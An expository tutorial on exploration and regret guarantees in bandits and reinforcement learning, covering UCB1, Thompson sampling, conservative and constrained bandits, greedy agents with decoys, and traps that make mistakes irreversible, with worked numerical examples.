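# Exploration and Regret Guarantees in Environments That Punish Exploration

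## Why learning agents explore, and how regret measures the cost

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results, and uses them to choose better. At first it does not know what its actions are worth, and often it can find out only by taking them. Exploration is taking an action for what the agent may learn from it, when another action looks better. This usually means giving up some reward, and the standard measure of the loss is regret, which is the reward a well-informed policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on regret.

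Such theorems usually rest on assumptions that look mild: a bad trial loses a limited amount of reward, the agent can try again, and the environment doesn't change because the agent experimented. Many environments break at least one of these assumptions. The bound may then fail, or it may remain true but no longer mean what a reader would hope.

### A choice between two machines

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model in which exploration matters. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", but the problem predates the name. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) traces it to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected that it was cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to be working.

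A player has two machines to choose from, with payoffs taken from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023). Machine A pays 50 cents on every play. Machine B pays a dollar with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, an average of 75 cents. The player does not know these payoffs. In each round, the player picks one machine and sees only what that machine pays. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) points out that an algorithm that only ever plays one machine cannot determine whether another is better.

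The environment is whatever returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, in this case the pair of machines. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action given what it has seen. "Always play A" and "play each machine ten times, then stay with the one that paid more" are both policies.

This environment is forgiving because each play of B is a fresh draw at the same odds, whatever the player did before, so the current choice has no effect on later rewards. Lattimore and Szepesvári count this among the limits of the bandit framework, which leaves out any need to plan ahead and is much simpler as a result.

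Reinforcement learning covers the general case, in which actions change what happens later. The environment has a state, actions can change that state, and the available rewards depend on it. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Foster and Rakhlin use a combination lock to show how much harder exploration is in this setting. The agent starts at one end of a chain and makes H choices in a row between two actions. The correct action moves it one link along, the incorrect one ends the attempt, and only the last link gives a reward. An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability 1/2^H, which is about one attempt in a million when H is 20.

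In the lock, at least, the agent returns to the start after every attempt. That restart is also an assumption, and it fails in an environment with a trap, a situation the agent cannot leave and in which it earns less than it could have elsewhere.

### Regret over T rounds

Let the agent follow a policy π for T rounds, and let π* be the policy chosen for comparison. The regret is

R(T) = E_π*[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] − E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

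where r_t is the reward in round t, and E_π averages over the luck of the environment and over any random choices in π. In the bandit the natural comparison is with always playing the best machine, and the formula reduces to

R(T) = T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ(a) is the mean reward of action a, μ* is the highest mean, and a_t is the action in round t. For the two machines μ* is 75 cents. Every play of A therefore adds 25 cents to the regret. A play of B adds nothing, even when B happens to pay nothing, because only the choice counts and not the luck of the draw. Someone who plays A 40 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 10 dollars. The same bookkeeping works for any number of actions: for each one, multiply its gap (how far its mean falls short of the best) by the expected number of times the agent takes it, and add up the results.

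Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that R(T)/T goes to zero. Suppose an agent's regret, in dollars, is the square root of T. After 100 rounds it has lost 10 dollars, and after a million rounds 1,000 dollars. The total keeps growing, but the average loss per round has fallen from ten cents to a tenth of a cent. With linear regret, the average loss does not go to zero. Sublinear regret is a relatively weak objective, as Lattimore and Szepesvári call it, because although the agent eventually earns nearly as much per round as the comparison policy, that may take a very long time.

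They warn that regret is an average. The policy with the higher expected total reward may also have a fair chance of a low one, so someone averse to risk could sensibly prefer the policy with more regret. They also warn that regret measures the loss from not knowing the environment only if the best policy is among those compared. If the benchmark is bad, an agent can have low regret and still perform badly.

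### How an agent that never explores gets stuck

A greedy agent keeps an average of the rewards from each action. It tries every action once to start these averages, then always takes the action with the highest average and never explores again.

Suppose the agent plays A once, gets 50 cents, and then plays B once. With probability 1/4, B pays nothing. In that case, the averages are 50 cents and zero, so the agent plays A again. A always pays 50 cents, so its average doesn't change, and B's average stays at zero because the agent no longer plays B. The agent therefore plays A forever, losing an average of 25 cents a round compared with playing B, or roughly 250 dollars by round 1,000.

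Foster and Rakhlin give the figure of 1/4, but the full risk of getting stuck is somewhat higher. Even if the first play of B pays out, two blanks straight afterwards lower B's average to 33 cents, below A's. When all such runs are counted, the chance of getting stuck is 1/3 if the agent breaks ties in favour of B, and 1/2 if it favours A.

The greedy rule fails because the player sees only what the chosen machine paid. If the player could see what both machines paid in every round, B's average would recover whichever machine the player chose, and the greedy rule would do well. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that greedy regret is usually linear without this feedback, because one unlucky draw can make the best action look bad, and the agent then never tries it again.

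### Three ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy adds random trials to the greedy rule:

1. Work out the average reward of each action so far.
2. With probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest average. With probability ε, pick an action uniformly at random.
3. Record the reward and go back to step 1.

With ε at 0.1, the stuck player tries B about once in twenty rounds, and B's average climbs towards 75 cents. But if ε stays at 0.1 after the player has found the better machine, the player keeps returning to A about once in twenty rounds. This loses an average of 1.25 cents a round, so regret is again linear. To avoid this, ε has to shrink as the number of rounds grows. Slivkins points out another flaw that remains even when ε shrinks. The schedule of trials ignores the rewards seen so far, so the agent spends as many random trials on a hopeless action as on a promising one.

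Optimism ties the trials to the evidence. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm credits each action with the highest mean reward that the observations leave plausible, and takes the action with the most credit. The version known as UCB1 goes like this:

1. Take each action once.
2. For each action, add to its average reward a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action.
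3. Take the action with the highest sum.
4. Record the reward and go back to step 2.

In the unlucky start, with payoffs in dollars and T at 1,000, both machines get a bonus of 3.72 after one play each, so A scores 4.22 and B scores 3.72. The agent plays A, which cuts A's bonus to 2.63 and its score to 3.13, so in the next round the agent returns to B. Scores this early are far above any possible payoff, but only their order matters. An action can score highest because its average is high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and every further trial shrinks its bonus. Except in ties, the agent chooses nothing at random. Its past observations determine its next action, and no round is set aside for experimenting.

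Thompson sampling, which goes back to the 1933 article, does use chance, but in the beliefs rather than in the action:

1. Start with a probability for each hypothesis about the environment.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
3. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
4. Update the probabilities in the light of the reward, by Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2.

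Suppose the player knows that A pays 50 cents and initially treats every win rate for B from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If B loses on the first try, the probability that it wins more than half the time falls to 1/4, so the player tries B in the next round with that probability. In general, the agent chooses each action with a probability equal to its current belief that the action is best, so it tries a poor action less often as evidence against it accumulates.

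Optimism and Thompson sampling both carry over to MDPs, where the agent has to try out whole courses of action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent samples a complete model of the environment at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends, before updating. UCRL2, an optimistic counterpart, puts confidence intervals around every parameter of the model and plans for the most favourable MDP inside them. On the combination lock, an agent using either method that has found the first three right actions can go straight back to the third link and try something new there, whereas an agent exploring at random has to guess the whole combination in one go.

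### What a regret claim is relative to

A claim that an algorithm has sublinear regret must specify which policy or set of policies the algorithm is compared with, and in which class of environments the claim is meant to hold. Murphy includes both in the notation and defines worst-case regret as the largest regret over all models in the class.

Whether an agent's regret is zero or linear can depend on the policy it is compared with. Suppose machine A now pays a dollar in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds, while B does the opposite. Over T rounds, with T even, an agent that always plays A earns T/2 dollars. Always playing B would have earned the same, so the agent has zero regret against the best single machine. But a policy that plays A in odd rounds and B in even rounds earns T dollars, so the agent's regret against that policy is T/2, which is linear in T.

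In adversarial bandits, rewards may follow any pattern, provided that whoever sets them does not know the agent's actions. Researchers usually compare the agent with single fixed actions in this setting, because no agent can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best sequence of actions. Dynamic regret is stricter. It compares the agent with the best policy at each moment, and a useful bound on it requires some limit on how much the environment changes.

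The class of environments matters as much. With a larger class, the agent knows less at the outset, so a guarantee that covers the whole class is harder to obtain and more valuable. The argument against greedy agents also depends on the class. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports simulations with Gaussian rewards in which the greedy rule beats UCB over a middle range of problem sizes, while UCB does better when the horizon is long. The paper also proves near-optimal worst-case bounds for a greedy agent that uses a random subset of a very large number of arms. Presumably, wrongly rejecting a good arm does little harm when there are hundreds, because another is nearly as good, but it can do much more harm when there are only two.

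The first formula above scores the comparison policy in a fresh run of the environment. Work on adversarial bandits commonly scores it on the rewards that were available while the agent was playing. The two methods give the same result if those rewards do not depend on earlier actions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the second method, the standard definition, is inadequate against an adversary that adapts to the agent. The usual replacement is policy regret, which allows the environment to respond to the comparison policy's own actions.

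### Questions for judging a guarantee

For the two slot machines, every question below has a comfortable answer. For any other environment it is worth asking them in this order:

1. How much does a bad action cost, compared with the losses for which someone proved the bound?
2. Can the agent undo it, or does one mistake lower everything it can earn afterwards?
3. Does the environment respond to the agent's past actions, so that another policy would have met different rewards?
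4. Does it respond to the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent acts as well as the action it takes?
5. Does it respond to the exploring itself, so that the same action pays less when the agent takes it as an experiment?
6. Does the agent reason about its own choice, so that its beliefs about what it will do affect what it does?

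## Reading a regret bound and pricing costly actions

A penalty that harms only the current round is the mildest departure from the example of the two slot machines. The standard theorems still hold, but their regret bounds grow, sometimes so much that they no longer limit regret. How fast they grow depends on the algorithm and on where reward size enters the proof.

### How fast regret grows when payoffs are fixed

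An agent chooses among K actions, each with a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and Δ denotes an action's gap. If the agent explores at a constant rate ε, its regret grows linearly, as it did with the two slot machines, because on average it loses at least ε/K times the sum of the gaps in every round.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, let the exploration rate fall over time instead. Their agent explores in round t with probability cK/(d²t), or always while that number is above 1, where c is a constant larger than about 5 and d is no larger than the smallest gap. The chance of taking a given poor action in round t is then at most about c/(d²t). Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives roughly ln T, so regret is logarithmic. To choose d, the designer needs a lower limit on the gap before the agent has learned anything.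 In their simulations, a well-tuned schedule beat nearly every rival, but its performance fell quickly when the tuning was wrong.

UCB1 does without that knowledge. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret after T rounds is at most

8 ln T · Σ(1/Δ) + (1 + π²/3) · ΣΔ

where both sums run over the poor actions. (Their bonus contains the number of the current round in place of T, so the agent need not know when play will end.) For the two slot machines the gap is 0.25, and after 1,000 rounds the bound is 222 dollars. Playing the wrong machine every time would lose 250, so at that point the theorem promises almost nothing. After a million rounds the bound is 443 dollars, against a possible loss of 250,000.

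Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no algorithm can improve on a logarithm, provided that its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment of the class. The proviso excludes an agent that always plays B, which has no regret if B is best and linear regret if it isn't. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state the theorem for payoffs of 0 or 1. As T grows, the agent must take each poor action at least about ln T / kl(μ, μ*) times on average, where μ is that action's mean, μ* is the best mean, and

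kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how hard it is to mistake one win rate for the other. The logarithm reflects how evidence accumulates. Each play of a poor action cuts the chance of confusing it with a better one by a roughly constant factor, and an agent with T rounds ahead of it can afford that confusion with a probability of only about 1/T.

Suppose machine A paid a dollar half the time instead of a steady 50 cents. Then kl is 0.144, and over a million rounds the Lai–Robbins figure is 96 plays of A, a loss of 24 dollars. The UCB1 theorem's upper bound is about 1,770 plays. Some of that difference comes from slack in the proof, and some from a real weakness of UCB1, whose bonus does not depend on the shape of the reward distribution.

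Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins rate. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) contains the first logarithmic regret bound for the algorithm, of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³ for two actions. Kaufmann and colleagues then proved that with payoffs of 0 or 1 and a uniform prior, the leading term matches the lower bound, including the constant. Agrawal and Goyal reached the same rate with a different proof in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). These theorems hold for each fixed set of payoffs, so they don't require the agent's prior to be accurate.

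All of these bounds contain 1/Δ or a similar term, so they become useless when two actions are nearly equal. But choosing the slightly worse action then loses little reward. An action with gap Δ loses at most TΔ in T rounds, however often the agent takes it, and at most about (ln T)/Δ by the logarithmic bound. The smaller of these two limits is largest when Δ is near √((ln T)/T). For K actions, the same balancing gives a regret bound of order √(KT ln T), whatever the gaps. Agrawal and Goyal proved this worst-case bound for Thompson sampling, and it also holds for UCB1. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) in some environment, and a variant of UCB called MOSS attains that rate.

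With two actions and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is 141, and the hardest gaps are around √(K/T), or 0.014. The worst case in such a bound is therefore a pair of actions that are hard to tell apart. It does not include an action that does great harm, because the theorem assumes that the loss in any round is at most 1.

Some bounds for Thompson sampling are weaker because they limit only the average regret over environments drawn from the agent's prior. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) proves that this average is at most 14√(KT) for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1. Regret in an environment with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 could still be a thousand times the average without breaking the bound.

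### Where the UCB proof uses its assumptions

The proof for UCB1 is short enough to follow in full, and each assumption has a definite place in it.

1. Since regret adds up each poor action's gap times its expected number of plays, it is enough to limit how often the agent takes one poor action.
2. Suppose the agent takes that action in round t. Its score, meaning its average plus its bonus, must then be at least the best action's score. This can happen only if the best action's average is too low by at least its bonus, or the poor action's average is too high by at least its bonus, or the gap is smaller than twice the poor action's bonus.
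3. The bonus after n plays is √(2 ln t/n). Once n reaches 8 ln T/Δ², twice the bonus is no larger than the gap, and from then on only a misleading average can make the agent take the poor action.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n rewards between 0 and 1 with a common mean μ misses μ by a or more, in a given direction, with probability at most exp(−2na²). Setting a equal to the bonus gives t⁻⁴.
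5. The number of plays behind each average depends on luck, so the proof adds up the probabilities for every possible pair of counts. There are at most t² pairs in round t, which gives 2/t² for the round and π²/3 over all rounds.
6. The expected number of plays is therefore at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by the gap gives the theorem.

Step 4 uses the assumption that rewards are bounded. A wider range of rewards makes averages less reliable, so a bonus designed for rewards between 0 and 1 fails more often than the proof allows.

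The same step also relies on the fixed distribution, through the common mean μ. Auer and colleagues note that the proof needs less than full independence. It only requires that the expected reward of an action, given all its earlier rewards, is always μ, and rewards of different actions may depend on each other. But if A's mean rose from 0.5 to 1 halfway through, an agent that had settled on B would rarely try A by then, and A's old rewards would still lower its average.

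The proof also assumes that an action's mean reward doesn't depend on why the agent took it. This is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation, which labels rewards only by action and count. "The seventh reward from A" has mean μ whether the agent chose A because it looked best, because its bonus was large, or because of a coin toss. If the reason changed the reward, the average would mix two different quantities, and steps 2 and 4 would no longer be about the same μ. ("Checking whether the environment penalises exploration itself" covers this case.) Step 1 also requires that a poor play add its gap to the regret once and not affect later rounds, which fails when a penalty can end the agent's run.

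### What a larger penalty does

Suppose two actions differ by Δ in mean reward, and an epsilon-greedy agent plays 10,000 rounds with ε fixed at 0.1, picking uniformly when it explores. It explores in about 1,000 rounds and takes the worse action in half of them. Exploration alone therefore adds about 500Δ to regret, which is 50 if the gap is 0.1 and 5,000 if the gap is 10. Regret grows linearly with the number of rounds in both cases, but only the smaller loss may be tolerable.

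A better growth rate may not help at the horizon that matters. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, take the decaying schedule above with c = 6 and d = 0.1. The agent explores in every one of the first 1,200 rounds and in about 3,700 of the first 10,000, which loses it around 187 in total reward. The constant rate has a worse guarantee but loses only 50 over the same 10,000 rounds. The decaying schedule has the smaller total loss only after nearly 60,000 rounds, though by a million rounds it has lost about 460 to exploration, compared with 5,000 for the constant rate.

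An agent that adjusts its exploration to the rewards it observes can have low regret even when the gap is large. Suppose the rewards of each action scatter around their mean no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the agent knows this. Over T rounds, a standard version of UCB then has a regret of at most 3Δ + 16 ln T/Δ for each poor action with gap Δ. For a gap of 10 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 45, because the agent needs only a few trials to identify the poor action. The epsilon-greedy agent, which explores on a fixed schedule, loses 5,000.

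Things are worse when the penalty is rare, because then it widens the range of rewards by much more than it moves the mean. If rewards lie in an interval of width B, one can divide them by B, run UCB1, and multiply the result by B. Each poor action then contributes

8B² ln T/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

to the bound. When the penalty itself makes the gap, so that Δ is close to B, the leading term is about 8B ln T and grows in proportion to the penalty. But B² also multiplies the terms of actions that carry no penalty at all. Take a harmless action with a gap of 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, its leading term falls below the cost of playing it in every round after about 7,100 rounds. If some other action can occasionally lose 99, so that B is 100, the same thing takes about 150 million rounds.

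Part of this is avoidable. Auer and colleagues tried a version of UCB1 that estimates each action's variance and shrinks the bonus when rewards vary little. It did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. Later variance-based algorithms have a bound of order (B + σ²/Δ) ln T per action, where σ² is the variance. For a harmless action, the reward range then affects the bound only through the B term.

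None of these refinements helps an agent that assumes the wrong range of rewards. Suppose an action pays a dollar almost every time but loses 10,000 dollars once in a thousand plays on average, while the alternative always pays 50 cents. The action's true mean is about −9 dollars, but it pays a dollar every time until the first loss. An agent that keeps choosing the action until it sees a loss will choose it 1,000 times on average, with an expected regret of about 9,500 dollars. In 37% of runs, it will see no loss in the first 1,000 plays. The designer has to supply the size of the worst outcome because the agent can't infer it from rewards that don't yet include a loss.

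### Staying close to a baseline

A designer may accept exploration in the long run but be unable to tolerate its early losses. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company whose website already earns decent revenue. Its manager wants to test other versions but cannot lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. The paper therefore requires that, after every round t, the mean rewards of the actions taken so far add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the mean reward of the baseline action and α is the share the company can give up.

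Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, puts a check in front of ordinary UCB:

1. UCB proposes the action with the highest score.
2. The agent adds up pessimistic estimates (the lower ends of the confidence intervals) of the mean rewards of all the actions it has taken, and includes the proposed one.
3. If the total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

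Suppose the baseline averages 50 cents a round and α is 0.1, so the agent must average at least 45 cents. At the start, it has to allow for an untried action paying nothing. Each baseline play adds 5 cents to its reserve and a trial could use up 45, so the agent plays the baseline nine times and makes its first trial in round 10. With α at 0.01, the first trial comes in round 100. Wu and colleagues assume mean rewards between 0 and 1, but the same arithmetic applies to penalties. If a trial could lose 100 dollars and α were 0.1, the agent would need about 2,000 baseline plays first.

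With high probability, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round and has a regret of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what UCB would lose anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. In the example 1/(αμ₀) is 20, or 200 with α at 0.01, and apart from L this price doesn't grow with T. The obvious alternative is to play only the baseline until the reserve can cover anything UCB might lose, and then to run UCB unchecked. That multiplies the whole square-root term by 1/(αμ₀).

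The extra regret from the constraint is close to unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting the constraint has regret, in some environment, of at least order √(KT) or K/(αμ₀), whichever is larger. This holds even if the constraint applies only to the final total. Their version of the method for adversarial bandits adds more regret, of order KL²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether that much is necessary.

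The permitted shortfall, αμ₀t, grows with every round, and learning depends on that growth. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) cites a result that if an agent sees only the reward of the action it takes, keeping its regret against a fixed baseline constant makes its worst-case regret against the other actions linear. A fixed allowance permits only a limited number of losing trials, which may be too few to find a slightly better action. An agent that sees the reward every action would have given avoids this problem, because it can learn about the alternatives while playing the baseline.

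The constraint also leaves the company exposed to bad luck, because it applies to mean rewards and the company's finances depend on the rewards it actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the reward the agent has actually accumulated, for a baseline with a known constant payoff.

### Limits that apply in every round

A running total lets an agent offset a very bad round with earlier good ones. That works for revenue, but not for the dose of a drug or the load on a bridge, where each round has to be acceptable by itself.

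Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, study limits of this second sort. An action, such as a mixture of ingredients, is a point in a d-dimensional convex set. Its reward and costs are unknown linear functions of the point, and the agent sees noisy measurements of them after each action. The agent has to keep every expected cost under a known limit. Regret adds up only the shortfalls in reward relative to the best permitted action, and risk adds up only the excesses over the limits, so staying under the limits in one round doesn't offset exceeding them in another.

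An agent can keep risk at exactly zero only if it knows a safe action before it starts. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) explains, for the related setting of slowly changing constraints, that without a known safe starting point even the first action might break a limit. Given such an action, the method of Gangrade and Saligrama works as follows.

1. Estimate the reward and cost functions from the data so far.
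2. Add random noise to the estimates, as in Thompson sampling. One shared random vector shifts the reward estimate one way and every cost estimate the other way, which often enough makes the best permitted action look both permitted and attractive.
3. Find the best action under the shifted estimates.
4. Move from that action towards the safe one until the confidence intervals rule out a violation, and play the resulting mixture.

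In step 4, the agent gives up reward to stay safe. Suppose the safe action is Γ below the limit and earns Δ less than the best permitted action, and the action from step 3 might exceed the limit by w. The mixture is certain to be safe if the safe action's share is w/(Γ + w), which reduces reward by about Δ·w/(Γ + w). With Δ = 0.4 and w = 0.05, the loss in that round is 0.13 if the margin Γ is 0.1 and 0.33 if it is 0.01. Over many rounds, w shrinks as the agent learns, and the total regret includes a factor of 1 + Δ/Γ.

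Gangrade and Saligrama give two further variants for agents that have no known safe action. The rates below leave out constants and logarithms.

| Variant | What must hold beforehand | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | The agent knows one safe action with a margin | (1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T) | 0, with high probability |
| E-COLTS | Some action is safe with a margin, but the agent need not know which | (1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T) for the most favourable such action, plus a term that doesn't grow with T | √(d³T) |
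| R-COLTS | Some action satisfies the limits | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

S-COLTS has the same rate as earlier efficient methods with zero violations, but needs less computation. For agents that accept some violations, earlier methods had to solve an NP-hard problem in every round. The trade-off between regret and violations remains. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a lower bound under which either regret or total violation must grow at least as fast as √T, so an agent without a known safe action cannot keep both logarithmic in T.

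The zero in the table depends heavily on the linear model. In that model, the agent can learn about actions further out from measurements near the safe action, and convexity lets it approach them in small steps. With a list of unrelated actions, the agent could never learn from safe play whether an untried one is harmful.

It also concerns expected costs. An action with an expected cost of 0.9 against a limit of 1 is safe in this sense, but if the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2, the actual cost exceeds the limit in about 31% of rounds. *Safety by Design* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the actual cost stay below the threshold with high probability. Its agent knows only an upper bound on the noise's spread, so it has to stay further below the threshold to allow for the noise.

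In MDPs, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) is more permissive and lets the agent break limits while it explores. Staying below a limit at one step does not offset exceeding it at another, and the aim is for both regret and total violation to grow sublinearly. The only safety assumption is that some safe policy exists from the starting state. A sublinear bound on total violation is useful if harm is proportional to the excess and does not persist, but it offers very little protection when the agent must not break a limit even once.

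### When exploration can be left out

When trials cause large losses, the way to lose least on them is to make none on purpose. The greedy agent in the two-machine example got stuck, but it had no knowledge connecting the two machines' payoffs. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determine exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy agent from getting stuck. Their agent has a finite list of possible reward functions, each giving a mean reward for every action, and the true function is on the list. After some initial data, the agent picks the function that best fits the rewards so far by least squares, takes that function's best action, and repeats.

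The agent fails because of a decoy, a function on the list that gives the correct mean for its own best action, even though that action is actually a poor one. If machine A pays an average of 50 cents and machine B pays 75, the function "A pays 50, B pays 25" is a decoy. An agent that believes it after a bad start will keep playing A. Since A yields an average of 50 cents whether the decoy is true or false, the agent will never see evidence against the decoy.

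Now suppose the designer knows that the two averages add up to $1.25. This rules out the decoy, because if A averages 50 cents, B must average 75. Knowing that the better machine averages at least 70 cents would also rule it out, since a machine that averages 50 cents could not then be the better one.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the true function has no decoy on the list, greedy regret is at most the length of the initial phase plus a term of order (K/Γ)² log t. Here Γ is now the smallest nonzero difference, at any action, between the true function and another function on the list. They also prove that if there is a decoy and the initial data consist of one sample of each action, then with some positive probability the agent takes the decoy's action forever, so expected regret is linear.

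Both halves have weak constants. The proved lower limit on the chance of getting stuck can be tiny, and (K/Γ)² is 40,000 with two actions and possible means spaced 0.01 apart. The failure theorem covers only a greedy agent that starts with one sample per action, so more initial data may keep the agent from getting stuck.

The greedy agent fails under most of the reward structures that researchers study. This happens on almost all instances when rewards are linear or polynomial in the action, or when the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. It can succeed when each round brings some context, such as a new patient's history, provided that the contexts are varied enough and rewards are linear. The agent then tries different actions without deliberately exploring, because different actions look best for different patients. Greedy agents have also done well with hundreds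 of actions, but those results rely on many of the actions being near-optimal. They don't conflict with the failure theorem, which keeps the set of actions fixed as the number of rounds grows.

A designer who does not know the true function can still check every function on the list for decoys. If none has a decoy, exploration is unnecessary. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the problem is then easy for any algorithm that avoids actions it has confidently identified as poor. The greedy agent is still not safe, because it will take a harmful action whenever the best-fitting function ranks that action first, and because someone has to collect the initial data.

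Leaving out exploration has another drawback, which regret on the current task doesn't measure. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, consider a designer who uses the data from one task to choose a fixed policy for the next. For example, a health app might first reward healthy behaviour and later also take into account how often people respond. An agent with low regret on the first task has mostly stopped taking the actions that looked poor there, and one of those may be best under the new reward.

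For some such changes they prove that, in the worst case, the loss per round on the second task times the square root of the regret on the first is at least a constant. An agent with the usual √T regret over 10,000 rounds then loses on the order of 0.1 per round on the second task, whereas pure exploration would have reduced this to the order of 0.01. If the second task also lasts 10,000 rounds, then under their formula for the best compromise, ignoring constants, the agent acts at random in about one round in 22 throughout the first task.

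## Checking whether a mistake can be undone

In the bandit proofs, a bad action adds its gap to the regret once, and the agent has the same choices in the next round. If a bad action can lower everything the agent earns afterwards, the loss from one trial grows with the number of rounds left, and no algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment. Some published guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Others measure regret in a way that leaves out the lasting harm from a mistake, and the two kinds of guarantee can look much the same.

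### Two environments that differ in one action

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it. The smallest example has two actions, a and b. In environment 1, action a leads to a state with reward 1 in every round ("heaven"), and action b leads to a state with reward 0 in every round ("hell"). The agent can't leave either state. Environment 2 is the same with a and b swapped.

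Before its first action the agent has seen nothing that could tell it which environment it is in, so it takes a with the same probability p in both. Over T rounds:

- In environment 1, the best policy earns T and the agent earns pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T.
- In environment 2, its regret is pT.

The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both, and no algorithm has a better worst case.

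The proof makes no assumption about how the agent learns or how much it can compute. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that knowing the rest of the problem's structure doesn't help. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, expected regret is at least T/2. The proof for UCB1 fails at its first step, because here one poor play adds T to the regret instead of the action's gap. Confidence intervals don't help, because the agent first observes the fatal action's result when it is already in hell.

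Researchers who want sublinear regret in MDPs therefore assume that the states are connected. In a weakly communicating MDP, for example, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

An MDP is still a narrow model, because the next reward depends only on the current state and action. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) lets the reward depend on the whole history. It assumes only that the true environment is on a countable list, such as the list of all computable environments, and that the agent's prior gives every environment on the list a positive probability.

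Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts them. The reward in round k has weight γ_k, and the weights from round t onwards add up to a finite number Γ_t. After a history h_t, the value of a policy π is

V^π(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E_π[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …]

which also lies between 0 and 1. V*(h_t) is the highest value that any policy can attain from that history. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of rounds the agent must look ahead before the remaining weights make up less than a share ε of Γ_t. If γ_k is 0.99^k and ε is 0.01, it is 459 rounds.

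In this version of Thompson sampling, the agent keeps each draw for longer than in the bandit version. It follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t) rounds, where ε_t shrinks towards zero over time, and then draws again from its updated beliefs. The agent commits for a whole horizon because some policies give reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions. An agent that drew a new environment every round could keep abandoning such sequences before finishing them.

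Leike and colleagues prove that, whichever environment on the list is the true one, the average of V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) goes to zero. This is asymptotic optimality in mean. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the intuition by considering what the agent might draw:

- If the best policy for the drawn environment is also nearly best in the true one, the draw does no harm.
- If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent's rewards fall short of the prediction, and it lowers that environment's probability.
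- If the drawn environment predicts too little, the agent may see nothing that contradicts it, since the two environments can behave identically along the path the agent takes. But the true environment never loses all its probability. The agent keeps returning to good policies, and the rewards they bring contradict the pessimistic prediction.

This reasoning is easy to make exact when environments are deterministic. When rewards are random, bad luck can look like a bad environment, and the actual proof uses a different, statistical argument.

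Convergence in mean allows bad mistakes to go on forever, as long as they become increasingly unlikely. The strong form of asymptotic optimality requires the difference itself to go to zero with probability 1. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling fails to achieve this, and no deterministic policy can achieve it for all computable environments. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a randomising agent called Inq that can.

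### From near-optimal value to sublinear regret

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the history that the agent has reached. Regret compares it with a policy that has been acting since round 1. Recoverability connects the two. An environment is recoverable if

sup_π |E_π*[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞

where π* is the best policy and sup_π picks out the worst case over all policies. In words, let the worst possible policy act until round t and then switch to the best one. The value lost by switching so late must shrink to nothing as t grows. In the heaven-and-hell example the worst policy goes to hell, the difference is 1 at every t, and the condition fails.

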